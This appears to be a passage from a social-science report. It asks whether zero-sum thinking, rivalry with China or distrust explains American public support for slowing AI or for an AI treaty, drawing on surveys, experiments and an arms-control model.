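A direct test would start with the four statements of the zero-sum index and the AI statements in both directions, then measure the rival explanations. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has suitable seven-point questions on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, how predictable its consequences are, and whether a country should work with others even if that means giving up some sovereignty. Researchers would also ask about political party and about trust in the government, AI companies and China.

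Next, they would randomly assign people to write a few sentences about AI and workers, AI and human control, AI and China, or an unrelated subject. Everyone would then answer questions about a pause, a tax on AI companies to fund payments to the public, and a treaty with China. Half would read that inspectors could verify the treaty. If higher zero-sum scores predicted more support for a pause among people who wrote about workers and less among people who wrote about China, the restraint view would be right about workers and the rivalry view would be right about China. If the scores did not predict people's answers in any group, even before controlling for danger, the other-causes view would be the best explanation.

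The survey would have to be large. Suppose a one-standard-deviation rise in the index changes support by 0.1 standard deviations more in one writing group than in another. Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or about 6,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Trying to change people's general outlook instead would take many more participants. Tolkin's exercise about a memorable sports result raised zero-sum scores by about a sixth of a standard deviation. If the index affected support for a pause by 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the size of its link with redistribution among high earners, the exercise would shift support by only about 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 14,000 people in each of two groups. Changing which pairing people have in mind would take a smaller experiment, but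 it wouldn't show whether a general zero-sum outlook causes the opinions that go with it.

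## Do people see AI's gains as human losses?

The restraint view works only if people believe somebody loses when AI gains. Researchers have studied that belief most directly for humans and machines, mostly to learn whether it stops people from using a product. For workers and owners, the best recent evidence is a poll about who will benefit from AI at work.

### When a machine acts on its own

In *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis asked whether people think that more autonomy for machines means less for themselves. They call this domain-specific belief a "zero-sum autonomy mindset", and define autonomy as the capacity to start and carry out actions independently. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner that decides for itself when to clean may feel that she has lost some control over her home, though she also has a spare hour each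 week.

In two surveys with representative samples, a majority of respondents saw AI's gains as human losses. The researchers then examined the effects of this belief in three experiments and a field study on social media. The surveys and studies had 39,004 participants in total. The researchers concluded that the belief causes people to avoid adopting new technology.

The same team had reported six earlier studies in *Zero-Sum Beliefs in Autonomy Influence Consumer Perception and Use of Autonomous Products* (Goergen, Nyilasy and de Bellis, 2023), one of them with a large representative panel of consumers. They argued that autonomous products in fact give their owners more autonomy by saving time and taking over chores. The team's Autonomy Lab at the University of St. Gallen still lists a theory of zero-sum autonomy among its ongoing projects.

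Only abstracts of this research appear to be public, and they omit the size of the majority, how the researchers strengthened or weakened the belief, and the size of the effect on adoption. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the findings but not their size. The large total number of participants doesn't help much, because a field study on social media can reach thousands of people, and the three experiments that best support the causal claim may have been far smaller.

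It is also debatable whether people who hold the belief are mistaken. The owner of the vacuum cleaner saves an hour by giving up a decision. If she tells a researcher that the machine's independence reduces her own, she may be right about the decision but not be counting the hour. That decision is trivial, but an AI agent that spends her money or answers her letters takes over decisions she may care about a great deal, and it is less obvious that the saved time is worth it.

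Nyilasy and colleagues found that "unfixing" people's perceptions of autonomy reduced the aversion. This presumably means persuading people that humans and machines don't share a fixed amount of autonomy. Aligning the technology's goals with people's own also reduced the aversion. Unfixing targets the zero-sum belief, whereas shared goals could leave the belief in place but make it matter less. A woman who lets her brother manage her bank account has less control over it, but she won't mind if she is sure he wants what she wants. If shared goals reduce aversion to AI in general, some of what looks like zero-sum thinking may be doubt about whose goals AI serves.

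### Threats to human identity

Besides a loss of control, people may fear that AI threatens human identity. Jiaqian Wang's *Defending Human Identity* (2026) reports ten studies on zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI. Wang presented them as a poster at a psychology convention in Barcelona in May 2026, and again only the abstract appears to be public. According to Wang, people who think AI gains at humans' expense come to see it as a threat to human identity. They respond with what Wang calls "competence denial" and "identification refusal", and they become averse to AI. The names suggest that people deny AI is good at the task and refuse to see anything of themselves in it. A literary translator might do both by telling herself that software can't judge tone and that what it produces isn't translation.

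Wang also found that the effect is stronger when the AI is superior and when the task is one that humans and AI share, and weaker when the task is dangerous. This makes sense if people are protecting something they value about being human. Many people might feel diminished by a program that writes better poems than they do, but few would feel that way about a robot that clears landmines. If superiority strengthens the effect, aversion should grow as AI systems overtake people at more of the tasks they take pride in.

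People who persuade themselves that AI is incompetent have less reason to fear it, and so less reason to want it slowed. Through this competence denial, a zero-sum belief could lower support for AI restraint even while making people less willing to use AI. Wang's abstract includes no policy question, so this is only a possibility, but the restraint view leaves it out.

### Describing an AI as autonomous

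The public abstracts don't show what participants read, but Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) published their materials for *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that solves problems and summarises information. Three of the experiments varied whether Corion was autonomous.

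In the autonomous version, Corion could switch itself on at any time. When a breeze cooled the room, it switched on, dropped its goal of doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead. In the other version, Corion was off when the same breeze came, and it stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. Participants then rated Corion and gave their opinions about AI in general.

The descriptions worked as intended. In the first experiment, 254 participants rated the autonomous Corion at 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the other Corion at 12. Those who read about the autonomous version also agreed more strongly that AI may be harmful, for example to future generations. The difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations. It was again statistically significant but smaller in two larger experiments, at roughly 0.24 standard deviations with 741 people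 and 0.11 with 1,451.

One possible reason comes from an older experiment, in which Złotowski and colleagues found that people had more negative attitudes towards autonomous robots than towards non-autonomous ones. According to *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most* (2024), which summarises the experiment, the difference was explained by perceived realistic threats, to things like jobs, and identity threats, to human uniqueness. Realistic threats roughly match the fears of a worker facing replacement, and identity threats those of Wang's participants.

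Participants who felt threatened weren't necessarily thinking in zero-sum terms, since some may only have feared an accident. Reading that Corion was autonomous also made participants agree more that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment, and in the first experiment this effect (0.44 standard deviations on one measure) was larger than the effect on perceived harm. The story may have encouraged sympathy, since all participants read that Corion's boss had made it work overtime after it took the blame for a mistake.

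### Who people expect to gain from AI at work

Corion had a boss, but none of the questions concerned who profited from its work. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) asked about that directly. In June 2026, Ipsos interviewed 1,533 Americans aged 18 to 75 who were employed or on the margins of the workforce. Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide progressive poll shows* describes as a liberal group, sponsored the survey.

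When asked who will benefit from the widespread use of AI at work, 16% of respondents said only business owners and executives, and 35% said mostly them. Another 27% expected owners and workers to benefit equally, 6% expected workers to get most or all of the benefit, and 14% thought nobody would benefit.

Expecting owners to take most of the gains, as 51% do, is not by itself a zero-sum belief, because workers could still gain a little. Another question comes closer, in which Ipsos asked respondents to choose between two descriptions of what AI will do in American workplaces. Two-thirds (67%) chose the one in which AI makes the worker experience worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers to be productive, and 30% chose the one in which it improves the experience by freeing up time and helping with harder tasks. Since 51% and 67% add up to 118%, between 18% and 51% of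 respondents must expect both that owners will take most of the gains and that workers will be worse off. Even these people may not see one as the cause of the other, though job cuts and extra pressure are plausible ways for owners to profit at workers' expense.

People were much less gloomy about their own work, as the table shows.

| What the question was about | AI makes it worse | AI makes it better | No effect |
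|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' experience in the US economy | 67% | 30% | Not offered |
| Respondent's line of work | 28% | 36% | 34% |
| Respondent's own job (employed people only) | 30% | 34% | 34% |

*Percentages from Ipsos. For a respondent's own job, "worse" combines those who expect AI to replace the job, to make some tasks harder, or to make the job less fulfilling.*

Some of the gap comes from the wording. The question about the whole economy had no neutral option, so people who expected little change had to choose one of the two descriptions or skip the question. Even so, many respondents seem to expect AI to hurt workers as a group without expecting it to hurt them personally.

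The sponsor's brief, Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), concludes that workers expect AI to deepen existing inequality. The survey's published AI questions don't mention inequality, but the conclusion is a fair inference from the answer about who benefits. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork told Semafor that the results were "yet another class divide", which is true of people's expectations for their own jobs. Four in ten of those earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. Among Black workers, 12% expected AI to replace them, compared with 4% of white workers. Among unemployed people, 41% thought AI was already having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of people in work.

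But there is no class divide over what AI will do to workers in general. Ipsos' own release, *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), reports that the two-thirds majority is consistent across race, gender, education and income. People with lower incomes and less education tend to score higher on the zero-sum index, so if a general zero-sum outlook were the main source of the pessimism, poorer and less educated workers should be more pessimistic than others. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since the groups differ only slightly on the index and Ipsos didn't measure zero-sum belief.

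The survey also omits rivalry between colleagues, which employees may care about more than their employer's profits. If two colleagues compete for one promotion and one uses AI better, her gain is the other's loss. Solberg, Traavik and Wong (2020) proposed that employees' willingness to join in digital changes at work depends partly on whether they see resources as fixed or expandable. *Devoured AI benevolence* similarly hypothesises that employees who think promotions and bonuses are strictly limited will be sceptical of new technology even when it treats them kindly. Somebody who resents AI for this reason might want better training from their employer and have no opinion about a pause.

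### From refusing a product to wanting a pause

No study of zero-sum beliefs about machines has asked participants whether they support a pause in AI development. People can reject a product for themselves without thinking that nobody should build it. A woman who thinks that a robot vacuum cleaner takes away her control can choose not to buy one. Her neighbour's vacuum cleaner does her no harm, so she has no reason to want the government to stop companies from making them.

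A truck driver can't protect his job by refusing to buy a self-driving truck, because the haulage company will buy one anyway. Only a rule that binds such companies would prevent his loss. Zero-sum beliefs should therefore lead to support for AI restraint mainly when people think that even those who don't use AI can lose from it, as with jobs or AI systems that control weapons or public services. Wang's identity threat probably belongs in this group too, since a novelist can feel diminished by a program she has never used.

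Some people may also refuse to use AI because they dislike conflict. *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations* argues that people tend to stay out of zero-sum situations entirely when they have a choice. Declining to use a product is an easy way to stay out, whereas campaigning for a pause means confronting the companies and the people who want the technology. Seeing AI as zero-sum could therefore lead someone to avoid it and keep quiet about it.

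The Ipsos survey suggests that using AI and worrying about it are fairly separate. About half of workers earning $100,000 or more use AI tools at work at least a few times a month, compared with about a quarter or fewer of those earning under $50,000, but the high earners are no more optimistic about AI's effects on workers in general. Employers' demands explain some of the use, but only 14% of regular users say they use AI only or mostly for that reason.

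Pauketat and colleagues come closest to measuring the whole step, because they asked participants whether they would support bans on advanced AI, including a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied autonomy, but did not significantly raise support for the bans in any of them. Yet people who thought AI more harmful were more likely to support the bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58.

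These results can be reconciled if perceived harm increases support for bans as much as their correlation suggests, because the experiments were too small to detect that effect reliably. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.51, so a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in perceived harm should raise support for bans by 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14. The researchers observed 0.12. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.14 takes about 1,600 people, and the experiment had 254. In the largest experiment, the same calculation gives an expected rise of only 0.06, which would take more than 8,000 people to detect. The observed change was almost exactly zero, but a sample of 1,451 is too small to distinguish zero from 0.06.

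The missing effect on bans therefore shows that learning that one AI system is more independent changes people's policy views very little, if at all, but it doesn't rule out that fear of AI influences those views. The correlation may exaggerate the influence of fear, because a general dislike of AI would make people agree both that it is harmful and that governments should ban it. The bans were also an imperfect match for the story, since someone alarmed by an office assistant that changes its own goals has no particular reason to object to AI-enhanced humans.

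Other evidence on whether fear leads to support for policy is mixed. According to Pauketat and colleagues, the older robot research found that people who read about autonomous robots were more in favour of halting robotics research, which is close to a pause. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey of 2,440 American adults in which shorter forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but hardly changed their support for retraining programmes and a universal basic income. Those policies compensate workers and do nothing to slow AI, so the result shows more about how slowly policy views change than about support for restraint.

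Nyilasy and colleagues already have a way of changing the zero-sum belief, so they or others could test directly whether it leads people to support a pause because they can't escape the loss. They would ask the same participants whether they would use an autonomous system and whether the government should pause its development. Half would read about a system they could choose to buy, and half about one their employer or city had already decided to use. If this explanation is right, changing the belief should affect support for a pause mostly in the second group, while in the first it should mainly affect whether people want the product.

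## Do people still want to slow AI if China might lead?

Pollsters have asked Americans about the pace of AI with and without mentioning China. Comparing the answers gives a rough idea of how much rivalry with China matters to respondents. None of the pollsters measured zero-sum beliefs, so any link between those beliefs and the answers is an inference.

### Support when nobody names a cost

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% called it too fast and 8% too slow. Majorities of both parties called it too fast, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

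The view that AI is advancing too quickly predates the summer's security incidents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held it in February, five months before the news of the Hugging Face attack. The incidents and the unusual calls from AI executives for a slowdown seem to have changed few minds. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the figure at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), so the choice of pollster made more difference than the passage of time.

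People who think AI is moving too fast may want safety tests, a pause, a permanent ban or no government action at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven.

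Support for such a measure depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which argues for government oversight of advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Roughly four in ten voters therefore chose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation. Some of the people who backed a pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey may also have wanted some kind of action rather than a pause in particular.

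*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* is based on an older academic survey, from mid-2023, but its exact wording is public. The researchers asked 1,099 adults how far they agreed with statements on a seven-point scale, with 4 as the midpoint. "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" averaged 4.90, and the opposite statement, beginning "I oppose", averaged 3.40. If everyone had answered both consistently, the second average would have been 3.10, so a few respondents seem to have agreed with whatever they read, as some do with zero-sum statements.

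Support for bans was nearly as high, averaging 4.66 for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans and 4.64 for a global ban on data centres big enough to train such systems. Only the global ban would clearly bind China, which should matter a lot to anyone worried about the rivalry. The scores are almost identical, so most respondents were probably not thinking about other countries when they answered.

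### Questions that name a cost

A trade-off question names a cost of a policy before asking people to choose. Some of the organisations that ask such questions have an interest in the answer. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a polling firm whose clients are mostly Democratic and progressive. America's New Majority Project, by contrast, is a polling project linked to Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House. It advises readers using its data that the threat of a Chinese lead can soften support for restrictions. The project's summary is undated, but it treats a 2022 White House document as a possible model for future laws, so the poll probably took place in 2023, well before DeepSeek made Chinese AI famous in the United States.

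News organisations have less at stake. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports on a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked voters about careful and rapid development. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) covers a question that named a downside unrelated to China. Politico polled on the subject at least twice in 2026. Its *Poll* (2026) gives May results for Donald Trump's voters, split by whether they identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a September poll of the wider public.

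| Poll | Choice, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Go slowly and get AI right, even if that delays breakthroughs, or go quickly, even with mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
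| Politico's *Poll*, May 2026, non-MAGA Trump voters | Safe, well-regulated AI, even if China develops faster, or AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | 54% for safe AI |
| Politico's *Poll*, May 2026, MAGA Trump voters | The same | 42% each |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Whether slowing down and potentially falling behind is acceptable, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |
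| America's New Majority Project, probably 2023, first asking | Limits on rapid AI development, or policies that allow it | 66% limits, 19% rapid |
| America's New Majority Project, after questions about China | The same | 50% limits, 33% rapid |

Voters favor caution by a wide margin when a poll doesn't make them weigh it against losing ground to China. Fox News listed a benefit for each option and no downsides, so voters could choose careful development without accepting that China might get ahead. Politico's May question was a harder test because both options had a downside and the respondents were Trump voters, who are keener than most to win the race. Even so, non-MAGA Trump voters mostly chose safety, and MAGA Trump voters were evenly divided.

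Change Research's majority and Politico's even split don't necessarily conflict, because the pollsters asked about different things. Change Research asked about stricter rules, which a voter can support while hoping that American companies stay ahead anyway. Politico asked in September about slowing down itself. The size of Change Research's majority also matters, but Swartz doesn't report it.

The same firm's 2025 survey suggests that naming China makes a difference to Republicans. In March 2025, Change Research asked about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in every party still preferred the rules. For the April 2026 question, where the tradeoff was China taking the lead, Swartz says only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The difference could reflect a smaller margin of support, different answer options or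 a change of mood over the year.

America's New Majority Project provides the cleanest comparison because it asked the same people the same question twice. Support for limits fell by 16 points and support for rapid development rose by 14, but half of the sample still wanted limits. If nobody switched to wanting limits, about a quarter of the people who had wanted them changed their answer.

The 14-point rise may overstate how much the prospect of China leading in AI changes people's views. Before answering the second time, respondents had considered whether the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI was a greater danger than rapid development at home. They had heard nothing comparable about accidents or lost jobs, which might have moved them back. Some people also change their answer when a pollster repeats a question, because they assume the pollster expects them to have learned something.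 A fairer test would leave out the China questions for a random half of the sample and compare the two halves.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose jobs AI threatens, commissioned another widely quoted poll. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported in March that safeguards and copyright protection were more popular than the view that America must lead China in technology. The poll measured agreement with each idea separately, so people could agree with both. Change Research found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to keep the American lead and to slow China's AI, although most also wanted stricter rules at home. It became clear which people valued more only when they had to choose.

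### How much Americans value the lead

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 people how much American leadership in AI matters, on a scale from 0 to 10. Of those surveyed, 72% answered 6 or higher, including 37% who answered 10. RAND concluded that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race that America must win.

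Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) makes the public seem less keen on US leadership. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43% called US leadership extremely or very important, 34% called it somewhat important and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Pew's results are closer to RAND's than the headline figures suggest, since 77% of Pew's respondents thought leadership at least somewhat important. But "somewhat important" is a weak commitment, and RAND's scale groups a 6 with a 9. Neither organisation asked what people would give up to keep the lead.

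RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader, and the answers were almost the same, with 38% choosing 10. People who knew AI products better cared more about American leadership, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from people's wider view of competition with China and has little to do with AI. If so, a zero-sum belief about China or distrust of its government could affect answers to AI questions, even among people who know nothing about AI.

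Many Americans do not believe that the United States leads in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. A question about giving up the lead to China therefore rests on a premise that most respondents don't accept. People who think China is already ahead may see little to lose from stricter rules, or they may conclude that the United States must not fall further behind. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% against 30%), which could be one reason they choose caution more readily.

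### Young people, Democrats and the zero-sum index

Young people and Democrats score higher on the zero-sum index, but Pew found that they care less about American leadership in AI, the opposite of what the rivalry view might lead us to expect. Among adults under 30, 26% called it extremely or very important, compared with 56% of people aged 65 and over. The figures were 34% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans, counting people who lean towards each party. The older poll by America's New Majority Project fits the age pattern, since 23% of Generation Z thought a Chinese lead was a greater danger than rapid American development, compared with 43% of all respondents.

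This fits poorly with the rivalry view but doesn't refute it. A pattern across groups may not hold among the people within them, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 60% of people under 30 and 40% of people over 64 have high zero-sum scores. The table shows, for two invented cases, the share of low and high scorers who call US leadership very important.

| Age group | High scorers care more about the lead | High scorers care less about the lead | Whole group, in both cases |
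|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% of low scorers, 34% of high scorers | 38% of low scorers, 18% of high scorers | 26% |
| Over 64 | 48% of low scorers, 68% of high scorers | 64% of low scorers, 44% of high scorers | 56% |

In one case a high score makes people of either age 20 points more likely to value the lead, as the rivalry view predicts, and in the other it makes them 20 points less likely. Pew would have published the same two averages in both cases. Older people in the example care more about the lead for a reason unrelated to zero-sum thinking, such as memories of the Cold War. Distinguishing the cases would require a survey that recorded both each person's index score and their opinion about leadership.

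The party gap is too wide for the index to explain. Strong Democrats score about 0.06 higher than strong Republicans. If that difference alone produced Pew's 20-point gap, moving from 0.25 to 0.75 on the index would have to change the share who value leadership by more than 160 percentage points, which is impossible. Party loyalty is a likelier cause, since Republicans have reason to adopt Trump's talk of a race.

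Opinions about the pace of AI fit the restraint view better, at least by party, since Democrats score higher on the index and are also more likely to say that AI is moving too fast. The same objection about averages applies here, and the polls conflict on age. Fortune reports that in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace than people aged 60 and over. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, though, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. Required government review of the most capable models had the support of 50% of the youngest voters, compared with 65% of all voters. The 2023 academic survey also found that older adults were somewhat more in favour of both slowdowns and bans.

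Small samples explain some of the disagreement. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) had only 215 respondents under 35, drawn from online panels that anyone can join, whereas NORC recruits its panel by random sampling. But a 32-point gap is too large to be chance. The polls also asked different questions, and a student can be excited about AI and still think that companies are rushing it. Until pollsters ask both age groups the same question and get the same pattern, age is poor evidence for the restraint view.

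### Why a mention of China changes some answers

The overall shift that America's New Majority Project recorded fits the rivalry view. That view also implies that people with zero-sum beliefs shift more than others, which these polls cannot show. People without zero-sum beliefs could also change their answer. Some may not want the United States to be the only country that slows down, as in the model of two racing states. Others may worry about accidents if Chinese companies build AI with fewer safeguards.

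For the restraint view, it matters more that half the sample still wanted limits. If they did so out of concern about jobs or human control, that concern is strong enough to persist after a reminder of the rivalry with China. But people who fear only a catastrophe would also stay in favour, and 63% of respondents in the poll that Goddard summarises saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A pollster could separate the motives by giving a different reason for slowing AI in each version of the question, such as protecting jobs or preventing accidents, and mentioning China in all of them.

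The evidence on party and perceived danger supports the other-causes view, since Trump voters put more weight on the lead and many people see a serious risk. But perceived danger cannot be the whole explanation. In Politico's September poll, 63% of respondents thought AI might destroy humanity. If about half of respondents would not accept a slowdown that meant falling behind, then at least 13% (63 + 50 − 100) held both views. They may have put the lead above safety, or they may have thought that a slowdown in one country would not make anybody safer, because a dangerous system built in China could harm Americans too.

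The trade-off questions that mentioned China described the United States slowing down while China kept going or caught up. People who said the United States should press on were rejecting that scenario, but they might accept limits that bound both countries if they expected China to comply. Most respondents to America's New Majority Project did not expect China to comply.

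## Is it zero-sum belief or distrust that limits support for an AI treaty?

In a poll probably taken in 2023, America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI. Distrust was highest among Republicans, at 82%, but 66% of Democrats shared it. People who expect China to cheat have a reason to oppose a treaty even if they don't believe that China's gains come at America's expense.

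A person with a zero-sum belief about China might oppose a treaty even if she expected China to keep it, because she counts any gain for China as a loss for America. A pollster who asks only whether people support a treaty cannot tell whether opposition comes from this belief or from distrust of China.

### What each kind of opponent wants from a treaty

The table shows what should follow from each objection if a person held only that one.

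| Feature of the treaty | Opponent who expects China to cheat | Opponent who counts China's gain as America's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can detect cheating | Strong reason to reconsider | Little reason, since inspectors do not change what China gains from a treaty it keeps |
| Limits leave the gap between the countries unchanged | Little reason, since China could break equal limits too | Strong reason, since China gains no ground |
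| Cheating brings heavy penalties | Strong reason, if the opponent believes that somebody will impose them | Some reason, since penalties would set China back |

In practice the objections can reinforce each other, as a model from arms control shows. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), studied how American presidents get treaties through the Senate. They left voters out of the model, but it describes a choice that anybody judging a treaty faces. Each country spends a share of its resources on its military, *m* for the home country and *n* for the rival. A person in the home country values the result at

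U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + n).

The first part is what the country has left to consume. The fraction is its share of whatever the two countries compete for, such as influence. The number *g* measures how much the person cares about that share compared with consumption, so hawks have a high *g*. The competition for shares is zero-sum, but the deal as a whole is not, because both countries can save money.

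Suppose both countries spend 0.4 and a treaty would cut each to 0.2. If the rival complies, the home country still has half of the contested good and 0.2 more to consume, so everybody gains 0.2 whatever their *g*. If the rival cheats and keeps spending 0.4, the home country's share falls from a half to a third, so a person gains 0.2 in consumption but loses *g*/6. Signing is worthwhile for that person only if the chance that the rival complies is at least 1 − 1.2/*g*.

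| *g* | Change if the rival complies | Change if the rival cheats | Confidence in the rival needed to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | None |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.3 | 60% |
| 6 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 80% |
| 12 | +0.2 | −1.8 | 90% |

*Calculated from Kreps and colleagues' formula with illustrative spending levels.*

All four people would favour the treaty if they were certain the rival would comply. As in the model of two racing states, the more someone cares about their country's relative position, the more they need to trust the rival. Someone can therefore reject an equal treaty and honestly give cheating as the reason, even though a less competitive person with the same opinion of the rival would accept it. Zero-sum thinkers probably have a high *g*, because they tend to want more defence spending.

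Under unequal terms that required the rival to cut only to 0.3, the home country's share would fall to 0.4 even if both sides complied. Anyone with a *g* above 2 would then refuse, however much they trusted the rival, so winning them over would take better terms rather than inspections.

The first row of the table shows why doves have trouble persuading sceptics. A person with a *g* of 0.6 would sign even if sure that the rival would cheat, so their assurance that the treaty is safe gives a sceptic no reason to believe it. Kreps and colleagues argue that dovish presidents therefore have to win over better-informed, more hawkish senators, usually with more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Barack Obama got the New START treaty with Russia ratified after agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons, whereas George W. Bush had no trouble with his own treaty.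 An American president who wanted an AI treaty might similarly have to promise more money for military AI.

### Why some Americans oppose arms talks

No known survey covers Americans' reasons for refusing an AI treaty with China, but one covers their reasons for opposing negotiations on a nuclear arms control treaty. *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports on an Ipsos survey of 1,000 adults in autumn 2023. Overall, 88% of respondents, and about 85% of Republicans, agreed that the United States should negotiate an arms control treaty with China. The researchers asked those who disagreed for their most compelling reason, and did the same for Russia.

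| Most compelling reason against talks | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| The country would cheat | 39% | 29% |
| It does not deserve talks because of its behaviour, for example towards Taiwan or Ukraine | 22% | 22% |
| The current US administration could not negotiate good terms | 13% | 19% |
| The United States should accept no limits, to keep nuclear superiority | About 10% | About 10% |

Only the last reason is clearly about staying ahead. Some people who feared bad terms may also have meant that the rival would gain more, so concern about relative gains could account for up to about 23% of the opposition to talks with China. That is well below the share who feared cheating. For Russia, the two reasons together account for 29%, the same as the share who feared cheating. Only about 120 people opposed talks with China, so each percentage could be off by several points, but the evidence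 favours distrust as the more common reason.

Distrust does not stop most people from wanting to negotiate. If the nuclear survey and the New Majority Project poll both represent the country, at least 62% of Americans (74 + 88 − 100) would distrust China's compliance and still want talks. Talks are easier to accept than a signed treaty because they commit nobody to anything. In the New Majority Project poll, at least 40% of respondents also wanted limits on AI at home without trusting China, and at least 24% still did after the pollster raised the threat of a Chinese lead.

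Professional sceptics of arms control combine zero-sum thinking with distrust. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, endorses the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control must fail between politically hostile countries, particularly when the opponent is authoritarian. It complains that Washington cares more about keeping negotiations alive than about relative power or the other side's compliance, and so avoids acting on violations. If that is right, inspectors will reassure a distrustful voter only if she also believes that her own government will respond to any violations they find.

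The public has been more forgiving than these sceptics. The University of Maryland's *Americans on Nuclear Weapons* reports that two-thirds of Americans, including most Republicans, opposed leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, even though the United States had accused Russia of violating it. They preferred to stay in and work harder to address both sides' concerns. More than eight in ten Americans wanted to keep having arms treaties with Russia.

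Respondents often learn about a treaty from the survey itself. Voice of the People describes a survey in which respondents were told that New START limited both sides' deployed warheads to equal levels and allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. The equal limits address the zero-sum objection and the inspections address distrust, so high support for the treaty would not show which feature people cared about.

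Opinions about such treaties are also shallow. Smetana and colleagues found that about half of their respondents had never heard of New START, and only 15% said they knew what it covered. The treaty has since ended, and NTI's *Risky Business* (2026), from an organisation that campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, reports broad support for new limits but little awareness that the old ones have expired. Smetana and colleagues warn that politicians could easily exploit fear of cheating. If an American president said that China was breaking an AI treaty, many people might quickly turn against it.

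### Which kinds of cooperation Americans accept

Americans do not oppose every kind of exchange with China. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 49% thought trade with China made the United States better off and 13% thought it made the country worse off. So at most 13% could believe that China gains from this trade at America's expense.

The same people were much warier about AI. Only 10% thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, while 53% thought they should not. For medical research, 39% favoured sharing. General distrust of China should lower both figures, so something about AI must account for the difference. Respondents may see AI as a contest, in which any help to China would lose the United States its lead. They may also see AI as easier to misuse than medicine, which would make them more cautious about a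 partner they distrust even if they had no zero-sum belief. A treaty on limits need not involve sharing research, so the 53% does not measure opposition to one.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), only 5% of 1,330 American adults expected AI to have a positive impact on US-China relations over the next decade, the lowest figure for any of the survey's seven subjects. But this is a prediction about the relationship, and people who expect AI to cause trouble between the two countries may want a treaty even more.

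### The 2019 arms-race experiment

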